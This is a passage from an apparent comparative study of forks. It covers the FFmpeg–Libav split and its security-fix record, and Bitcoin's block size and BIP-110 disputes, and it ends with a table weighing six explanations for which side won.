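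Decoders, like office programs, have to open files from strangers. Both libraries are written mostly in C, a language that does little to stop a faulty program from writing outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker can therefore build a malformed file that makes the decoder run the attacker's instructions. Andreas Cadhalpun (2015), who packaged FFmpeg for Debian, pointed out in the mailing list discussion *Select provider of libav\* libraries* that visiting a website or opening a folder of images can be enough to start a decoder. Users of these libraries need developers to write new code carefully but also to repair old code quickly.

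### The takeover of 2011

Eighteen developers announced on 18 January 2011 that a new team had taken over FFmpeg. The team did not include Michael Niedermayer, who had led the project for years. The announcement, *New FFmpeg maintainership* (Kinali, 2011), limited write access to seven maintainers. It also required at least one other developer "competent in the affected area" to approve every change, including the maintainers' own.

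Luca Barbato, one of the seven, gave the new team's reasons in *Demotivation, FUD and why I still contribute to Libav* (2015). He said Niedermayer had ignored the project's rules and belittled volunteers. Kostya Shishkov, another of the 18, added in *What happened to FFmpeg* that Niedermayer had never cared much whether others could understand his code. Niedermayer replied under Shishkov's post that he had tried to stay out of people's way, and that some of them had obstructed his work wherever they could. He was also fairly sure he had reviewed more patches than all of Libav's members together. In an earlier exchange, Niedermayer (2011) had admitted he was not the ideal "benevolent dictator", but thought nobody else in FFmpeg was either.

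Some developers disliked how the new team had acted. Vitor Sessak (2011) agreed that waiting for a consensus would have taken forever, but called it "simply rude" to tell the other developers only afterwards.

The new team had the repository and the servers, but FFmpeg's founder, Fabrice Bellard, owned the trademark and controlled the web address, and he sided with Niedermayer. In March the team renamed its project Libav. Niedermayer described its members as a minority whose takeover had failed. Biurrun (2011), in *Project renamed to Libav*, replied that this "minority" had produced more than 90% of the work going into Niedermayer's own repository. Libav counts as the fork mainly because it lost the name, since by its own reckoning it had most of the active developers.

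### Libav's rules and FFmpeg's habits

Barbato summed up Libav's main rule as "Nothing hits the tree before a second pair of eyes read the code". All code had to follow one style, and no part could be a "private garden" that only selected people changed. Libav's developers also redesigned the libraries' interfaces and removed formats that few people needed.

In the 2015 discussion, Reinhard Tartler, who worked on Libav and packaged it for Debian, said Libav blamed FFmpeg's poor interfaces on developers who had added unfinished, unreviewed work (Tartler, 2015). Other programs then came to rely on that work, which was the danger Fontaine had warned of at Node.js.

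FFmpeg did review code. *Reintroducing FFmpeg to Debian* (George, 2014) says that FFmpeg developers sent all but the simplest patches to the mailing list, even when no rule required it. *To be or not to be working with libav* (wm4, 2014) objects to a Libav developer's description of FFmpeg as "review-less".

George, an FFmpeg developer, thought Libav's review rule was really a way to control the project's direction, because reviewers could ask "do we want this patch?" as well as whether it was correct. Libav had removed a streaming server, the code that worked out a video's frame rate, and the option to stop a conversion by pressing a key, all of which FFmpeg kept. George complained that nobody at Libav had openly decided on this direction, and that the few people with commit access could ignore proposals they disliked. But he accepted that people who needed "serious professional" software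 might want a more tightly controlled project.

A second reader also helps only if that person understands the code. In a comment on Shishkov's post, a developer named Reimar said he had tried Libav's system and found the reviews slow, ill-informed and a hindrance. Niedermayer added that Libav had just merged a decoder with a hole that could let an attacker run code, although the decoder's author had mentioned security problems during the review. Niedermayer was a rival, and one bad merge doesn't discredit a rule, but the example shows that a patch can pass review before anyone deals with its faults.

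### Copying in one direction

By Barbato's account, Niedermayer began merging Libav's changes into FFmpeg every day more or less from the start. Corbet (2015), in *Why Debian returned to FFmpeg*, printed Cadhalpun's count of commits for the period since September 2014. It listed the 15 most active people in each repository. Libav's four leading developers appear in both lists, as does Niedermayer:

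| Developer | Commits in Libav | Commits in FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|
| Vittorio Giovara | 294 | 294 |
| Martin Storsjö | 253 | 252 |
| Anton Khirnov | 206 | 197 |
| Luca Barbato | 131 | 113 |
| Michael Niedermayer | 46 | 1,831 |
| Total for the 15 people listed | 1,157 | 3,758 |

The four Libav developers made 884 commits in their own project, and FFmpeg's repository contained 856 under their names, or 97% as many. Niedermayer had 1,831 commits in FFmpeg and 46 in Libav, less than 3% as many.

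Suppose each project finishes 100 changes of its own in a month and copies from the other at these rates. FFmpeg's users get 197 changes and Libav's get 103. If Libav's developers double their output to 200, Libav's users get 203 and FFmpeg's get 294. The gap shrinks only from 94 to 91, because FFmpeg copies almost everything Libav adds. Libav therefore could not overtake FFmpeg on features by working harder, and could only offer what FFmpeg would lose by merging everything, such as a smaller and tidier codebase.

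Both sides argued over the commit count. One of Corbet's readers said that the daily merges, and the small repairs they required, had inflated Niedermayer's total. Barbato made a similar complaint about the statistics on Debian's wiki. But one of the wiki's counts leaves out merge commits, and Niedermayer still has 1,850 commits over roughly the same period, though some of those may be repairs.

Apache's licence policy had kept LibreOffice's code out of OpenOffice, but no licence stopped Libav from copying FFmpeg's code. Libav's own rules made copying slow. Barbato explained that reviewers usually wanted so many changes to a patch from FFmpeg that writing a new one was often quicker. Tartler found many of FFmpeg's explanations of its patches terse or even wrong. Another of Corbet's readers had little sympathy, arguing that merging could have gone both ways and that Libav had chosen a policy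 that prevented it.

So FFmpeg benefited from Libav's reviews without doing the reviewing. Barbato called this unfair competition, and said a few people had left Libav because they didn't want FFmpeg's supporters using their unpaid work to disparage them. He also complained that the merges had at first disguised Libav under the name "qatar". The merging caused problems for FFmpeg too. It took up much of Niedermayer's time, and Tartler noted that FFmpeg ended up with several competing versions of some encoders and decoders.

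### What Google's fuzzing found

Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of damaged files and recording which ones make it crash. Mateusz Jurczyk and Gynvael Coldwind, security engineers at Google, began fuzzing FFmpeg after reading about a serious security hole in one of its simpler modules, which had under 400 lines of code. They explain in the longer version of their post that they collected about 7,000 sample files, then flipped bits, swapped bytes and cut files short. They ran the results through FFmpeg on some 2,000 processor cores. The first run took about a week and exposed around 130 separate problems. They felt that attackers could easily exploit 10% to 20% of them.

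They sent their findings to Niedermayer, who submitted the first fix in January 2012. They later reported bugs to Libav as well. By January 2014 FFmpeg had 1,120 fixes for bugs they had found, and Libav had 413. Niedermayer had written 750 of FFmpeg's fixes, about one a day for 23 months, but only 50 of these had reached Libav. FFmpeg had virtually all the fixes that Libav's developers had written. Google still advised people to isolate either library from the rest of the system before using it to open untrusted files.

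By May 2015 the gap had widened to 1,318 fixes in FFmpeg and 460 in Libav, according to an email from Jurczyk that Bálint Réczey (2015) forwarded to the Debian discussion. Jurczyk wrote that there were now "no bugs in FFmpeg that we are able to find" with Google's current files and methods. Libav still had hundreds, although Google had repeatedly sent the project's developers files that reproduced them.

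The difference between 1,318 and 460 overstates Libav's problem, because Libav supported fewer formats and some of the bugs were in code it didn't have. But Jurczyk had fuzzed Libav separately, and his "hundreds" refers to bugs Libav had.

Tartler answered that Libav took time to reproduce and understand each bug, and that its developers often found a better place for the repair, where it would fix several instances of the same mistake. He also said that Google's test files were hard to get, and that he had come to believe many of the crashes happened only in Google's own test setup. Moritz Mühlenhoff of Debian's security team disagreed. In a message on the Debian Wiki, he said that anyone could reproduce the crashes by building Libav with a standard tool for detecting memory errors. Libav had made several of its recent fixes only because he had asked Niedermayer for the files and reproduced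 the crashes himself. He attributed the neglect to a lack of people and "a general animosity".

Cadhalpun called looking for root causes commendable, but he asked for examples of Libav's better repairs, and he had an example of the delay. In June 2012 FFmpeg fixed a fault that let its decoder for Bink, a video format, read memory it shouldn't. Libav fixed the same fault three years later, during the Debian discussion.

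Mandatory review works best against bugs that developers are about to add. Many of the bugs Google found were already in the code that both projects had inherited, and Libav's review rule delayed fixing them. To keep up with Niedermayer, Libav would have needed one person to study and rewrite about one fix every day, and another to check it. Meanwhile, FFmpeg's fixes were public, so an attacker could read one and check whether Libav still had the same vulnerability. Libav might have done better to accept urgent fixes quickly and clean them up afterwards.

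This does not prove that mandatory review makes software less safe. FFmpeg had a developer working on it nearly full time and Libav did not, so Libav might have fallen behind under any rules. io.js also required review of every change, but it was gaining reviewers quickly. Libav kept its rule just as strict while its early contributors were gradually leaving and fewer people remained to do the reviews.

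### Debian changes its mind

Debian switched to Libav in 2011. Tartler, who maintained Debian's FFmpeg package, was one of the 18 people who had signed the takeover announcement. That March a colleague, Fabian, asked him whether the change had any technical reasons. Tartler later wrote that the two libraries had not differed at the time. When Cadhalpun (2014) proposed bringing FFmpeg back, he recalled that the drama of the split had not helped anyone make a technical decision.

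Many users never noticed the switch, but some who typed "ffmpeg" on a Debian system saw a warning that the program was "deprecated" and that they should use Libav's "avconv" instead. One of Corbet's readers found the warning misleading, since only Libav's copy of the command was going away.

Debian could have offered both libraries, but in 2014 its security team didn't think it could keep up with the security holes in both. The multimedia maintainers took up the question again in spring 2015. Jonas Smedegaard (2015) argued that a distributor that supports its releases for years should prefer the more conservative library. Tartler also thought slower development suited Debian, and called Libav the "prudent" choice. Cadhalpun replied that slow security fixes were anything but appealing.

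Other evidence also counted against Libav. Tartler conceded that its bug tracker was "dysfunctional". Libav had set out to maintain old releases for years, but it was about to stop supporting version 0.8, which Debian still used. FFmpeg had updated its even older 0.5 series as recently as November 2014. A participant in the same Debian discussion said that nearly everyone outside Libav's core team now sent patches only to FFmpeg.

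On 30 May Tartler wrote that he still found Libav's code cleaner and easier to extend, but that he couldn't "claim Libav to be superior to FFmpeg at this point". He no longer had time to maintain the package as he had before, and nobody else in Debian could contribute much to either project. He also warned that Debian would find it almost impossible to reverse the move.

Tartler's main worry was that FFmpeg depended on Niedermayer. He called Niedermayer's fixes the work of a genius that only another genius could understand, and doubted that anyone could replace him. In the commit table, the people on FFmpeg's list, excluding Niedermayer and the four Libav developers, made 1,071 commits, nearly as many as everyone on Libav's. So FFmpeg would probably have survived Niedermayer's departure, but he had written most of its security fixes, and commit counts don't show whether anyone else knew the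 old code well enough to continue that work.

On 8 July 2015 the maintainers chose FFmpeg. *Debian to switch back to ffmpeg* (Treglia, 2015) announced the decision and thanked Tartler for four years of "tremendous efforts". Barbato was relieved as well as bitter. In *My fun starts now* (2015), he wrote that Debian had asked Libav to look after very old releases, but that people with Debian addresses had contributed one patch over the years. He also wanted FFmpeg to publicly deny a rumour that Libav's people had stolen its hardware. A commenter from FFmpeg's side offered to publish a denial if Barbato wrote it.

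### What became of both projects

Niedermayer had offered in 2014 to resign if that would reunite the developers. One sceptic replied in *Reintroducing FFmpeg to Debian* that talks at the yearly developers' meeting always stalled because he wasn't there. He resigned as leader soon after Debian's decision, and wrote in *FFmpegs future and resigning as leader* that he hoped this would help the two teams come together before their code became too different for him to merge. The teams did not reunite. Libav made its last release in 2018, and its website was gone by the end of 2022.

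FFmpeg kept much of what Libav had made, including a new way of sharing video frames between parts of a program and code that decodes HEVC video on several processor cores at once. It also adopted Libav's new interfaces but, according to Cadhalpun, sometimes kept the old ones longer to give other programs time to adapt. Tartler thought FFmpeg had begun to maintain its old releases partly because of competition from Libav. So some of Libav's caution survived in FFmpeg, although Libav's mandatory review rule did not win over Debian.

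FFmpeg now has a formal channel for review. Its *Note to Github users* tells contributors to send patches to the mailing list or to Forgejo, a system for hosting and discussing code, and warns that the project will ignore GitHub pull requests because they bypass review.

### Bugs found by AI

In July 2025 Alexander Strasser proposed a policy on AI-generated contributions after FFmpeg had rejected one such set of patches. He argued in *Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions* that AI-written code often looks plausible but is subtly wrong, and that someone other than the submitter usually has to find and fix the mistakes. Gyan Doshi (2025) replied that the project couldn't keep out code that nobody had labelled as AI-generated, and that at best it could require contributors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the result. Niedermayer (2025) suggested a simpler principle,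 that tools should reduce the maintainers' workload.

Bug reports also added to that workload. In August Niedermayer listed 57 open issues from Google's automated fuzzing service, 17 of them security holes. Reports written entirely by Google's AI agent Big Sleep had also begun to arrive, and the stream of security problems had helped delay version 8.0. He asked for help and told volunteers to check with him before starting on a bug. He was still coordinating much of this work ten years after Tartler's warning.

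The dispute became public that November. Big Sleep had found a bug in a decoder for the video format of *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 computer game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reported that FFmpeg's maintainers asked why very rich companies should search volunteers' code for security flaws without supplying fixes. Google was also testing a policy of announcing a discovery within a week and starting a 90-day countdown to full disclosure, whether or not a fix was ready. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* noted that Google's security team believes this speeds up fixes, while many open source developers say it only puts more pressure on volunteers.

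The maintainers had a fair complaint about money, but the bug can still do harm even though the game is old. An attacker can send a file in an obscure format to someone who has never heard of that format, and the decoder may open the file automatically. This risk is the best argument for another of Libav's cautious policies, removing rarely used formats, because removing a decoder also removes its security holes.

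In June 2026 a security start-up reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg, all found by an autonomous AI agent. According to the headline of a Serbian news report, *AI otkrio više od 20 zero-day ranjivosti starih dve decenije* (2026), the flaws were two decades old. If so, they were in the code before the projects split, and years of fuzzing had missed them. Jurczyk had claimed only that his own methods found no more bugs in FFmpeg. His comparison with Libav still holds, but FFmpeg had more bugs in 2015 than his results suggested.

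Finding bugs has become easy, but people still have to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file transfer program curl, described the same problem in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (October 2026). He said that most reports are now of good quality, but that each takes hours or days to assess and few include a fix. FFmpeg has so far kept up its releases. Version 9.1 came out in November 2026 after three months of development, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск мультимедиа-пакета FFmpeg 9.1* (2026).

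## Bitcoin's block size limit: a conservative rule that survived

Between 2015 and 2017, Bitcoin's developers faced five attempts to loosen a strict limit on how many payments the network could carry. The limit held, even though companies with more than 80% of the network's computing power backed one of the attempts. Libav's review rule bound only its own developers, and users who disliked the results could switch to FFmpeg. Bitcoin's users, by contrast, run software that enforces the limit by rejecting anything that breaks it.

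### Blocks and the one-megabyte limit

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central operator. Its ledger, the blockchain, records every bitcoin payment. New payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Miners compete to produce each block by using specialised machines to make enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner collects new bitcoins plus the fees payers offered. Thousands of computers called nodes then independently check the block, each against its own copy of the rules, before accepting it.

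In 2010 Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, limited blocks to one megabyte, apparently to stop anyone from flooding the network with junk. A block of that size holds roughly 2,000 payments, so the network can process three or four a second. When people want to make more payments than that, they have to outbid each other for space.

Larger blocks carry more payments, but every node has to download and check them. Full one-megabyte blocks add about 53 gigabytes to the ledger each year, and full eight-megabyte blocks would add about 420. Nobody pays node operators for this. The limit's defenders feared that if running a node became too expensive, only companies would do it, and everyone else would have to trust those companies about what the ledger contained and which rules applied. Their opponents replied that computers and internet connections were improving quickly, and that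 Nakamoto had described in 2010 how the network could raise the limit later.

### Why a looser rule splits the network

Bitcoin Core is the main program for running a node. A rival version harms nobody as long as both programs accept the same blocks. In Bitcoin, a "hard fork" is a rule change that allows blocks the existing software rejects, though elsewhere the term can mean any rival project.

Raising the size limit is a hard fork. If a miner produces a two-megabyte block, nodes with the new rule accept it, while nodes with the old rule reject it and every later block that builds on it. This creates two ledgers and, in effect, two currencies, and anyone who owned bitcoins before the split owns the same number of each. The network avoids this only if almost everyone changes software together.

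A soft fork tightens the rules instead, so older nodes still accept every block that the new rules allow. When nodes receive two valid chains, they follow the one with more computing work behind it. If most miners adopt the tighter rule, their chain grows faster and the older nodes follow it without needing an update. A majority of miners can therefore tighten a rule for the whole network, but even a large majority can't loosen one for people who keep running the old software.

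### The attempts to raise the limit

| Rival | Began | Proposed limit | Condition for the change | High point of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin XT | August 2015 | 8 MB, doubling every two years to about 8 GB | 75% of the last 1,000 blocks, from January 2016 | A few per cent of blocks |
| Bitcoin Classic | February 2016 | 2 MB | 75% of the last 1,000 blocks | Under 10% of blocks |
| Bitcoin Unlimited | January 2016 | Each user's choice | None fixed in advance | About 40% of blocks, spring 2017 |
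| SegWit2x | May 2017 | 2 MB, in addition to Segregated Witness | 80% of blocks for Segregated Witness, with the larger limit about three months later | More than 80% of mining power |
| Bitcoin Cash | August 2017 | 8 MB, raised to 32 MB in 2018 | None; it started on a set date | Nearly a quarter of Bitcoin's price, December 2017 |

Mike Hearn and Gavin Andresen wrote Bitcoin XT. Andresen had led Bitcoin Core after Nakamoto left, so XT had a respected developer behind it. Hearn gave up in January 2016, sold his bitcoins and declared the currency a failure.

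Bitcoin Classic would have raised the limit by much less. Soon after its release, several Core developers met the heads of large mining companies in Hong Kong. The developers promised to write code for a larger limit, and the miners promised not to run rival software in the meantime. Some of the developers drafted proposals, but Core never adopted one, and supporters of larger blocks considered this a broken promise.

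Bitcoin Unlimited let each user decide which block sizes to accept. Critics objected that nodes with different settings could accept different versions of the ledger. Bitcoin Unlimited was also less reliable than Bitcoin Core. In March 2017, attackers exploited a bug to crash a large share of its nodes within hours.

In May 2017, 58 companies, including miners, exchanges and payment firms, agreed in New York to a compromise called SegWit2x. They would adopt Segregated Witness, an extension that Core's developers favoured, and then double the block size limit that November. Core's developers had not taken part in the agreement and opposed the increase. Many users said they would keep running Core, and traders betting on the outcome valued the proposed two-megabyte coin at a small fraction of a bitcoin. On 8 November, about a week before the change was due, the organisers cancelled it for lack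 of consensus. Mining power was not enough to push the change through, because miners pay for their electricity by selling coins and need buyers who accept them.

On 1 August 2017, supporters of Bitcoin Cash deliberately split the ledger when they began accepting blocks of up to eight megabytes without waiting for agreement.

### Bitcoin Cash since the split

A new chain that attracts few miners can stall. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty so that blocks arrive about every ten minutes, but it does so only once every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. If 90% of the miners leave, each block takes about 100 minutes and the next adjustment can be as much as 20 weeks away. Bitcoin Cash's developers prepared for this with an emergency rule that lowered the difficulty quickly when blocks were slow, and their chain kept running.

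Bitcoin Cash has kept running since it split from Bitcoin, with fees that are usually below a cent. But its price fell from nearly a quarter of Bitcoin's in December 2017 to less than 1% at the start of 2026. In 2025 it typically carried tens of thousands of payments a day, compared with several hundred thousand on Bitcoin, so most of its blocks would have fitted easily under the old one-megabyte limit. Its community also split in November 2018, when one faction left to start Bitcoin SV with a limit of 128 megabytes, and again in 2020.

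Anyone who wanted larger blocks has been able to use them since 2017, but few have chosen to. This isn't an entirely fair test, since Bitcoin kept the name, the exchanges and most of the merchants. People accept a currency largely because others do, which is a stronger reason to stay with the original than the familiar name that kept people downloading OpenOffice.

### Why the limit held

In January 2017, a mining pool running Bitcoin Unlimited produced a block 23 bytes over the limit. Other nodes rejected it automatically, so nobody had to notice the violation, complain or decide on a penalty. The pool lost a reward of about 13 bitcoins, then worth around $12,000.

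A permissive rival normally gains by moving first, but a miner who breaks Bitcoin's size limit alone only produces blocks that nobody else accepts. Each miner therefore had a reason to wait for the others. Programmers could adopt EGCS without waiting, because it worked whatever compiler other people used. Few cautious rules are enforced automatically by the people who receive the product, though customers or governments might do something similar for AI.

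Core's developers also relieved some of the pressure on the limit with Segregated Witness (SegWit). It moved the signatures that authorise payments into a separate part of the block, which older nodes don't count towards the limit. Upgraded nodes allow each block four million units, with an ordinary byte using four and a byte of signature data using one. A block without signature data is still limited to one megabyte, but one that is half signature data can reach 1.6 megabytes. Because the part that older nodes count stayed within one megabyte, they still accepted the new blocks, so SegWit was a soft fork and didn't split the chain.

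SegWit took effect in August 2017 after months of deadlock. Activation originally required 95% of blocks to signal support, and for a long time only about a third did. Some users then announced that from 1 August their nodes would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. Miners signalled support before the deadline, but most large pools had already agreed to SegWit in New York, so it is hard to say how much the users' threat contributed.

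The old limit therefore still applied to anyone who never upgraded, while the practical limit for everyone else rose by more than half. The ledger had grown to roughly 700 gigabytes by the end of 2025, which still fits on an inexpensive disk, so ordinary people can check it themselves.

### The case for larger blocks

The limit had drawbacks. In December 2017 the average fee for a payment briefly passed $50. Steam, a large online games shop, stopped accepting bitcoin that month because of high fees and unstable prices. Bitcoin's share of the total value of all cryptocurrencies had already fallen from more than 80% to about 40% in the first half of the year, although a speculative boom in new coins explains part of that. Since then, many people have sent digital money using stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar that mostly run on other networks. Supporters of larger blocks had predicted that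 payments would go elsewhere, and they largely did. Core's developers had expected small payments to move to systems built on top of Bitcoin, chiefly the Lightning Network, but relatively few people use them.

High fees can also create the dependence on companies that the limit's defenders hoped to prevent. Someone who can't afford to move coins on the ledger may leave them with an exchange and trust its records.

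The debate wasn't fair either. In August 2015 the moderators of r/Bitcoin, the largest discussion forum, banned posts promoting Bitcoin XT, arguing that a program with different rules was not Bitcoin. Many people moved to another forum, r/btc, and the two sides increasingly talked only among themselves. Attackers also flooded XT nodes with traffic to knock them offline. So it is hard to know how much support XT would have had in an open discussion, though the later rivals were widely known and failed too.

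### A looser default and a stricter rival

The next big dispute was about what blocks should contain. In late 2022, people began storing images and other files in Bitcoin's ledger, often as collectibles called Ordinals inscriptions. They put most of the data in the signature part of the block, where SegWit had lowered the fees for storing data.

Luke Dashjr, who maintains a stricter version of Core called Bitcoin Knots, wanted to filter this data out. He had long been cautious, and in 2017 had suggested cutting the block size limit to 300 kilobytes. In September 2023 he proposed extending one of Core's filters to cover the new methods. According to an essay published by Citadel21, that proposal was closed the following January, and in June 2025 Core's developers merged a change in the opposite direction.

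The change concerned OP_RETURN, a field for attaching a short note to a payment. By default, Core nodes did not pass on payments with more than 83 bytes in this field. Version 30, released in October 2025, raised the default to 100,000 bytes, which its release notes describe as effectively no limit. Users could set it back to 83, though *policy* (instagibbs, 2025), the proposal for the change, advised against custom values.

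The old default was much weaker than the block size limit. It governed only which payments a node passed on before they reached a block, and every node still accepted blocks containing larger notes. A miner who ignored the default lost nothing and could collect extra fees, and some miners let customers submit payments with larger notes directly. As Addair (2026) writes in *What BIP-110 Actually Proved*, a post for the bitcoin seller Bitcoin Well, the default mainly hid these notes from node operators until they appeared in a block. Core's supporters also argued that people who couldn't use OP_RETURN stored their data in ways that burdened nodes more.

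Many users still objected, and some switched to Knots. In June 2025, Bitcoin Core (2025) had said that its contributors could not dictate which software people ran, and that this freedom was the network's "primary safeguard against coercion". The number who switched is uncertain. Addair, using figures from the site Coin Dance, says Knots rose from almost nothing to more than a quarter of all nodes, then fell to about a fifth by August 2026. But Blockchain.News' *Bitcoin Knots Share Drops to 8.4% on Bitnod.es Data* (2025) reported a much lower share in November 2025. Protos' *Bitcoin Core versus Knots disagreements go parabolic* describes claims by Core's supporters that trackers double-counted about 40% of Knots nodes, and an estimate that the true share was only 2.6%.

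These counts are unreliable because each node reports its own version and one person can cheaply run hundreds of nodes. Even a correct count wouldn't have shown how effective the filter was, because a payment can get around it with just one route to a willing miner.

### BIP-110

Knots users could refuse to pass data on, but they still had to accept it once it was in a block. In October 2025 some of them proposed making the limits binding for a year, in what became known as Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 110, or BIP-110. *BIP 110* (Ohm, 2025), written under a pseudonym, credits Dashjr with the original draft. The proposal would have restored the 83-byte limit on OP_RETURN as a rule for blocks and banned most other single pieces of data longer than 256 bytes. Coins that existed before the change would have been exempt.

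Ohm's main argument resembles the case for the block size limit. Someone who stores a file in the ledger pays one miner once, but node operators receive none of the fee, even though they all have to download the file and many keep it indefinitely. Ohm adds that data competes with payments for space, which makes payments more expensive and pushes people towards payment companies. Supporters of larger blocks had made the same complaint about the limit.

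Ohm accepted that the proposal could not keep data out altogether. People could still split a file into pieces or disguise it as something else. The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) reported that one developer had embedded an image without using OP_RETURN or two other features that the proposal restricted. Ohm hoped that the extra cost and effort would discourage people and show that such data was unwelcome.

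BIP-110 tightened the rules, so it was a soft fork and could in principle have taken effect without a split. Ohm set the threshold for miner support at 55% of blocks in a two-week period, well below the usual 95%, because the matter was urgent and the rules temporary. If miners didn't reach it, nodes running BIP-110 would reject every block that did not signal support, starting with block 961,632. Users had made a very similar threat over SegWit in 2017.

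This time the miners mostly ignored it. In the last period before the deadline, 51 of 2,016 blocks (2.53%) signalled support. Twelve days before the split, orangesurf (2026) published a simulator for the dispute and expected the enforcing nodes to strand themselves on a chain with little mining power.

b10c.me's *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026) recorded what happened on 8 August:

- At 19:36 UTC a miner found block 961,632 without the required signal. Most nodes accepted it, and BIP-110 nodes rejected it.
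- At 20:12 another miner found an alternative block 961,632 that did signal, which surprised many observers and created a second chain.
- At 21:49 the BIP-110 chain gained its second block, by which time the main chain had reached 961,638.

No third block had followed by 11 August, when the main chain was more than 400 blocks ahead. Di Salvo adds in *BIP-110 Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Bitcoin Miners Refuse to Follow* that some customers of Ocean, the mining pool where Dashjr was chief technology officer, may not have known their machines were mining the BIP-110 chain. Ocean promised to reimburse them.

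The BIP-110 chain had no emergency rule like Bitcoin Cash's to make mining easier. Michael Saylor, an opponent of BIP-110 and the executive chairman of Strategy, a software company known for holding bitcoin, estimated that 99.85% of mining power was on the main chain. Dashjr's own estimate of the BIP-110 chain's share was close to the remaining 0.15%. With that share, a block takes about four and a half days, and the 2,016 blocks needed before mining becomes easier take about 25 years.

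On 9 August, Atack (2026) proposed in *BIP 110* to mark the proposal as closed. Greg Tonoski objected that it had taken effect and that an estimated 18,000 nodes were enforcing it. Another developer, Murch, replied that the network had rejected it. If Tonoski's figure was roughly right, thousands of nodes had enforced the stricter rule with little effect on anyone else. Nodes can refuse blocks but can't produce them, and they can put pressure on miners only if the people running them handle enough of the trade in bitcoins. In 2017, miners had believed that most of their buyers would reject larger blocks.

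The mechanism that protected the block size limit also defeated a rule whose supporters considered it more cautious. It favours whatever rule most users already enforce, strict or loose. Core could relax its 83-byte default on its own authority because that default was never one of the consensus rules that users enforce.

### The strict side's own hard fork

Dashjr had said on 5 August, before the split, that the only option if BIP-110 failed was to change how mining works. His side did so around the end of the month. *Draft BIP*, which he later submitted, specifies a switch to a different mining calculation at block 961,640. Existing machines can't perform it, so the miners who had rejected BIP-110 could not return and overwhelm the chain. The change also made the first new block about four million times easier to find.

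This was a hard fork, since older nodes, including those that had run BIP-110, would reject the new blocks. It also reduced the maximum block size. Dashjr still calls his chain Bitcoin and calls the one that nearly all miners stayed on "Spamcoin". In practice, like the founders of Bitcoin Cash nine years earlier, his supporters got the rules they wanted but in a separate currency that they would have to persuade other people to accept.

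## What decided the outcomes, and what surveys of many forks show

The table compares the six disputes. LLVM was a rival with its own code, and in the FFmpeg dispute the fork was the stricter side.

| Dispute | Rule, and what it protected | Who left | Who could copy from whom | Who enforced the rule | Project | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC and EGCS | Slow, selective merging, for a stable compiler | Most active developers | Each from the other | GCC's maintainers | Survived under EGCS's team | Gave way to open review and staged releases | Probably survived, but nobody measured it |
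| GCC and LLVM | Little access to GCC's internals, to keep compiler improvements free | Apple, some researchers and toolmakers | GCC from LLVM | The FSF | Survived beside a strong rival | Narrowed to a licence condition | Survived in GCC, largely lost elsewhere |
| Node.js and io.js | No release until its features were ready, so that users' programs kept working | Most leading developers | Each from the other | Joyent | Merged on io.js's terms | Moved to long-term support | Survived for users who choose it |
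| OpenOffice and LibreOffice | Specifications and tests before merging, for reliability | Most outside developers | LibreOffice from OpenOffice | Sun, then Oracle | OpenOffice barely maintained | Lapsed; LibreOffice reviews code instead | Unclear in LibreOffice, poor in OpenOffice |
| FFmpeg and Libav | A second reader for every change, for sound code | The strict side | In practice, FFmpeg from Libav | Libav's developers | FFmpeg survived, Libav ended | Ended with Libav | Partly survived in FFmpeg |
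| Bitcoin | One-megabyte limit on blocks, so that ordinary people could check the ledger | Supporters of larger blocks | Each from the other | Users' own nodes | Survived | Survived, with extra room for signatures | Largely survived |

Bitcoin is the only one of the six cases in which the stricter side kept its rule. But several of the purposes behind the rules survived, at least in part, after the rules had changed or disappeared. So a factor that explains which side won the developers or users may not explain whether anyone was still protected.

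### Six explanations

The side that kept the developers won in the cases of EGCS, io.js, LibreOffice and Bitcoin, where Core's developers opposed larger blocks. But Libav, by its own count, began with most of FFmpeg's active developers and still lost. Niedermayer's security fixes mattered more than a count of developers suggests, but nobody knows whose work matters most until a dispute is over, so an explanation that depends on this can't predict who will win. LLVM doesn't fit well either, because Apple paid for its own developers and didn't need any to leave GCC.

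A familiar name mainly helps a project keep its users. FFmpeg and Bitcoin kept their names and won, and io.js gave up its own name to take Node.js's. But EGCS won under a new name, and OpenOffice lost nearly all its developers despite keeping one of the best-known names in free software.

One-way copying explains a good deal about FFmpeg's win over Libav, but it doesn't explain why LLVM gained ground on GCC when the licences favoured GCC. LLVM probably gained because the two compilers were so different that GCC could use little of its code. LibreOffice could also copy from OpenOffice without the reverse being true, but it hardly needed to. One-way copying seems to matter only while the two codebases still resemble each other and the side that can't copy is producing a lot of code.

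Perhaps a protection lasts when the people who could remove it would suffer from its removal. Compiler developers depend on their own compiler, which may be why the EGCS team wrote down stricter tests soon after taking over GCC. Companies that sold support for Node.js supplied people to maintain its old versions. With LLVM, users of closed products such as Nvidia's compiler lost out, and they had no say. This idea explains fairly well which purposes survived, but it fails on FFmpeg, whose developers fixed security holes quickly although most of the harm would have fallen on strangers watching videos. It also fails on BIP-110, whose supporters had to store other people's files and couldn't stop it.

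Only Bitcoin's users could enforce the rule themselves, so a comparison within Bitcoin is more useful than one with the other five cases. Core's developers could relax the 83-byte default on notes, but five rivals failed to loosen the block size limit, which every node enforced. Enforcement by users doesn't always favour the old rule, though. In 2016 most users of Ethereum, another digital currency, accepted a hard fork that undid a large theft, and the chain that kept the old rules ended up worth a small fraction of the new one. Enforcement by users isn't necessary either, because GCC and Node.js kept much of what their rules protected without it.

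Narrowing a rule, or confining it to a separate release line, comes closest to explaining all the outcomes. GCC, Node.js and Bitcoin each did something like this, and Libav did not. The exception is GCC's plugin policy. The FSF narrowed it and still lost most of its influence over companies, probably because Apple had already been paying for LLVM for more than three years. Because GCC and Node.js changed their rules only after their developers had left, the changes may explain why the rules' purposes survived, but they can't explain why the forks won.

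With six explanations and six cases, some explanations were likely to fit by luck. A more serious problem is that the cases are famous.

### Why remembered forks mislead

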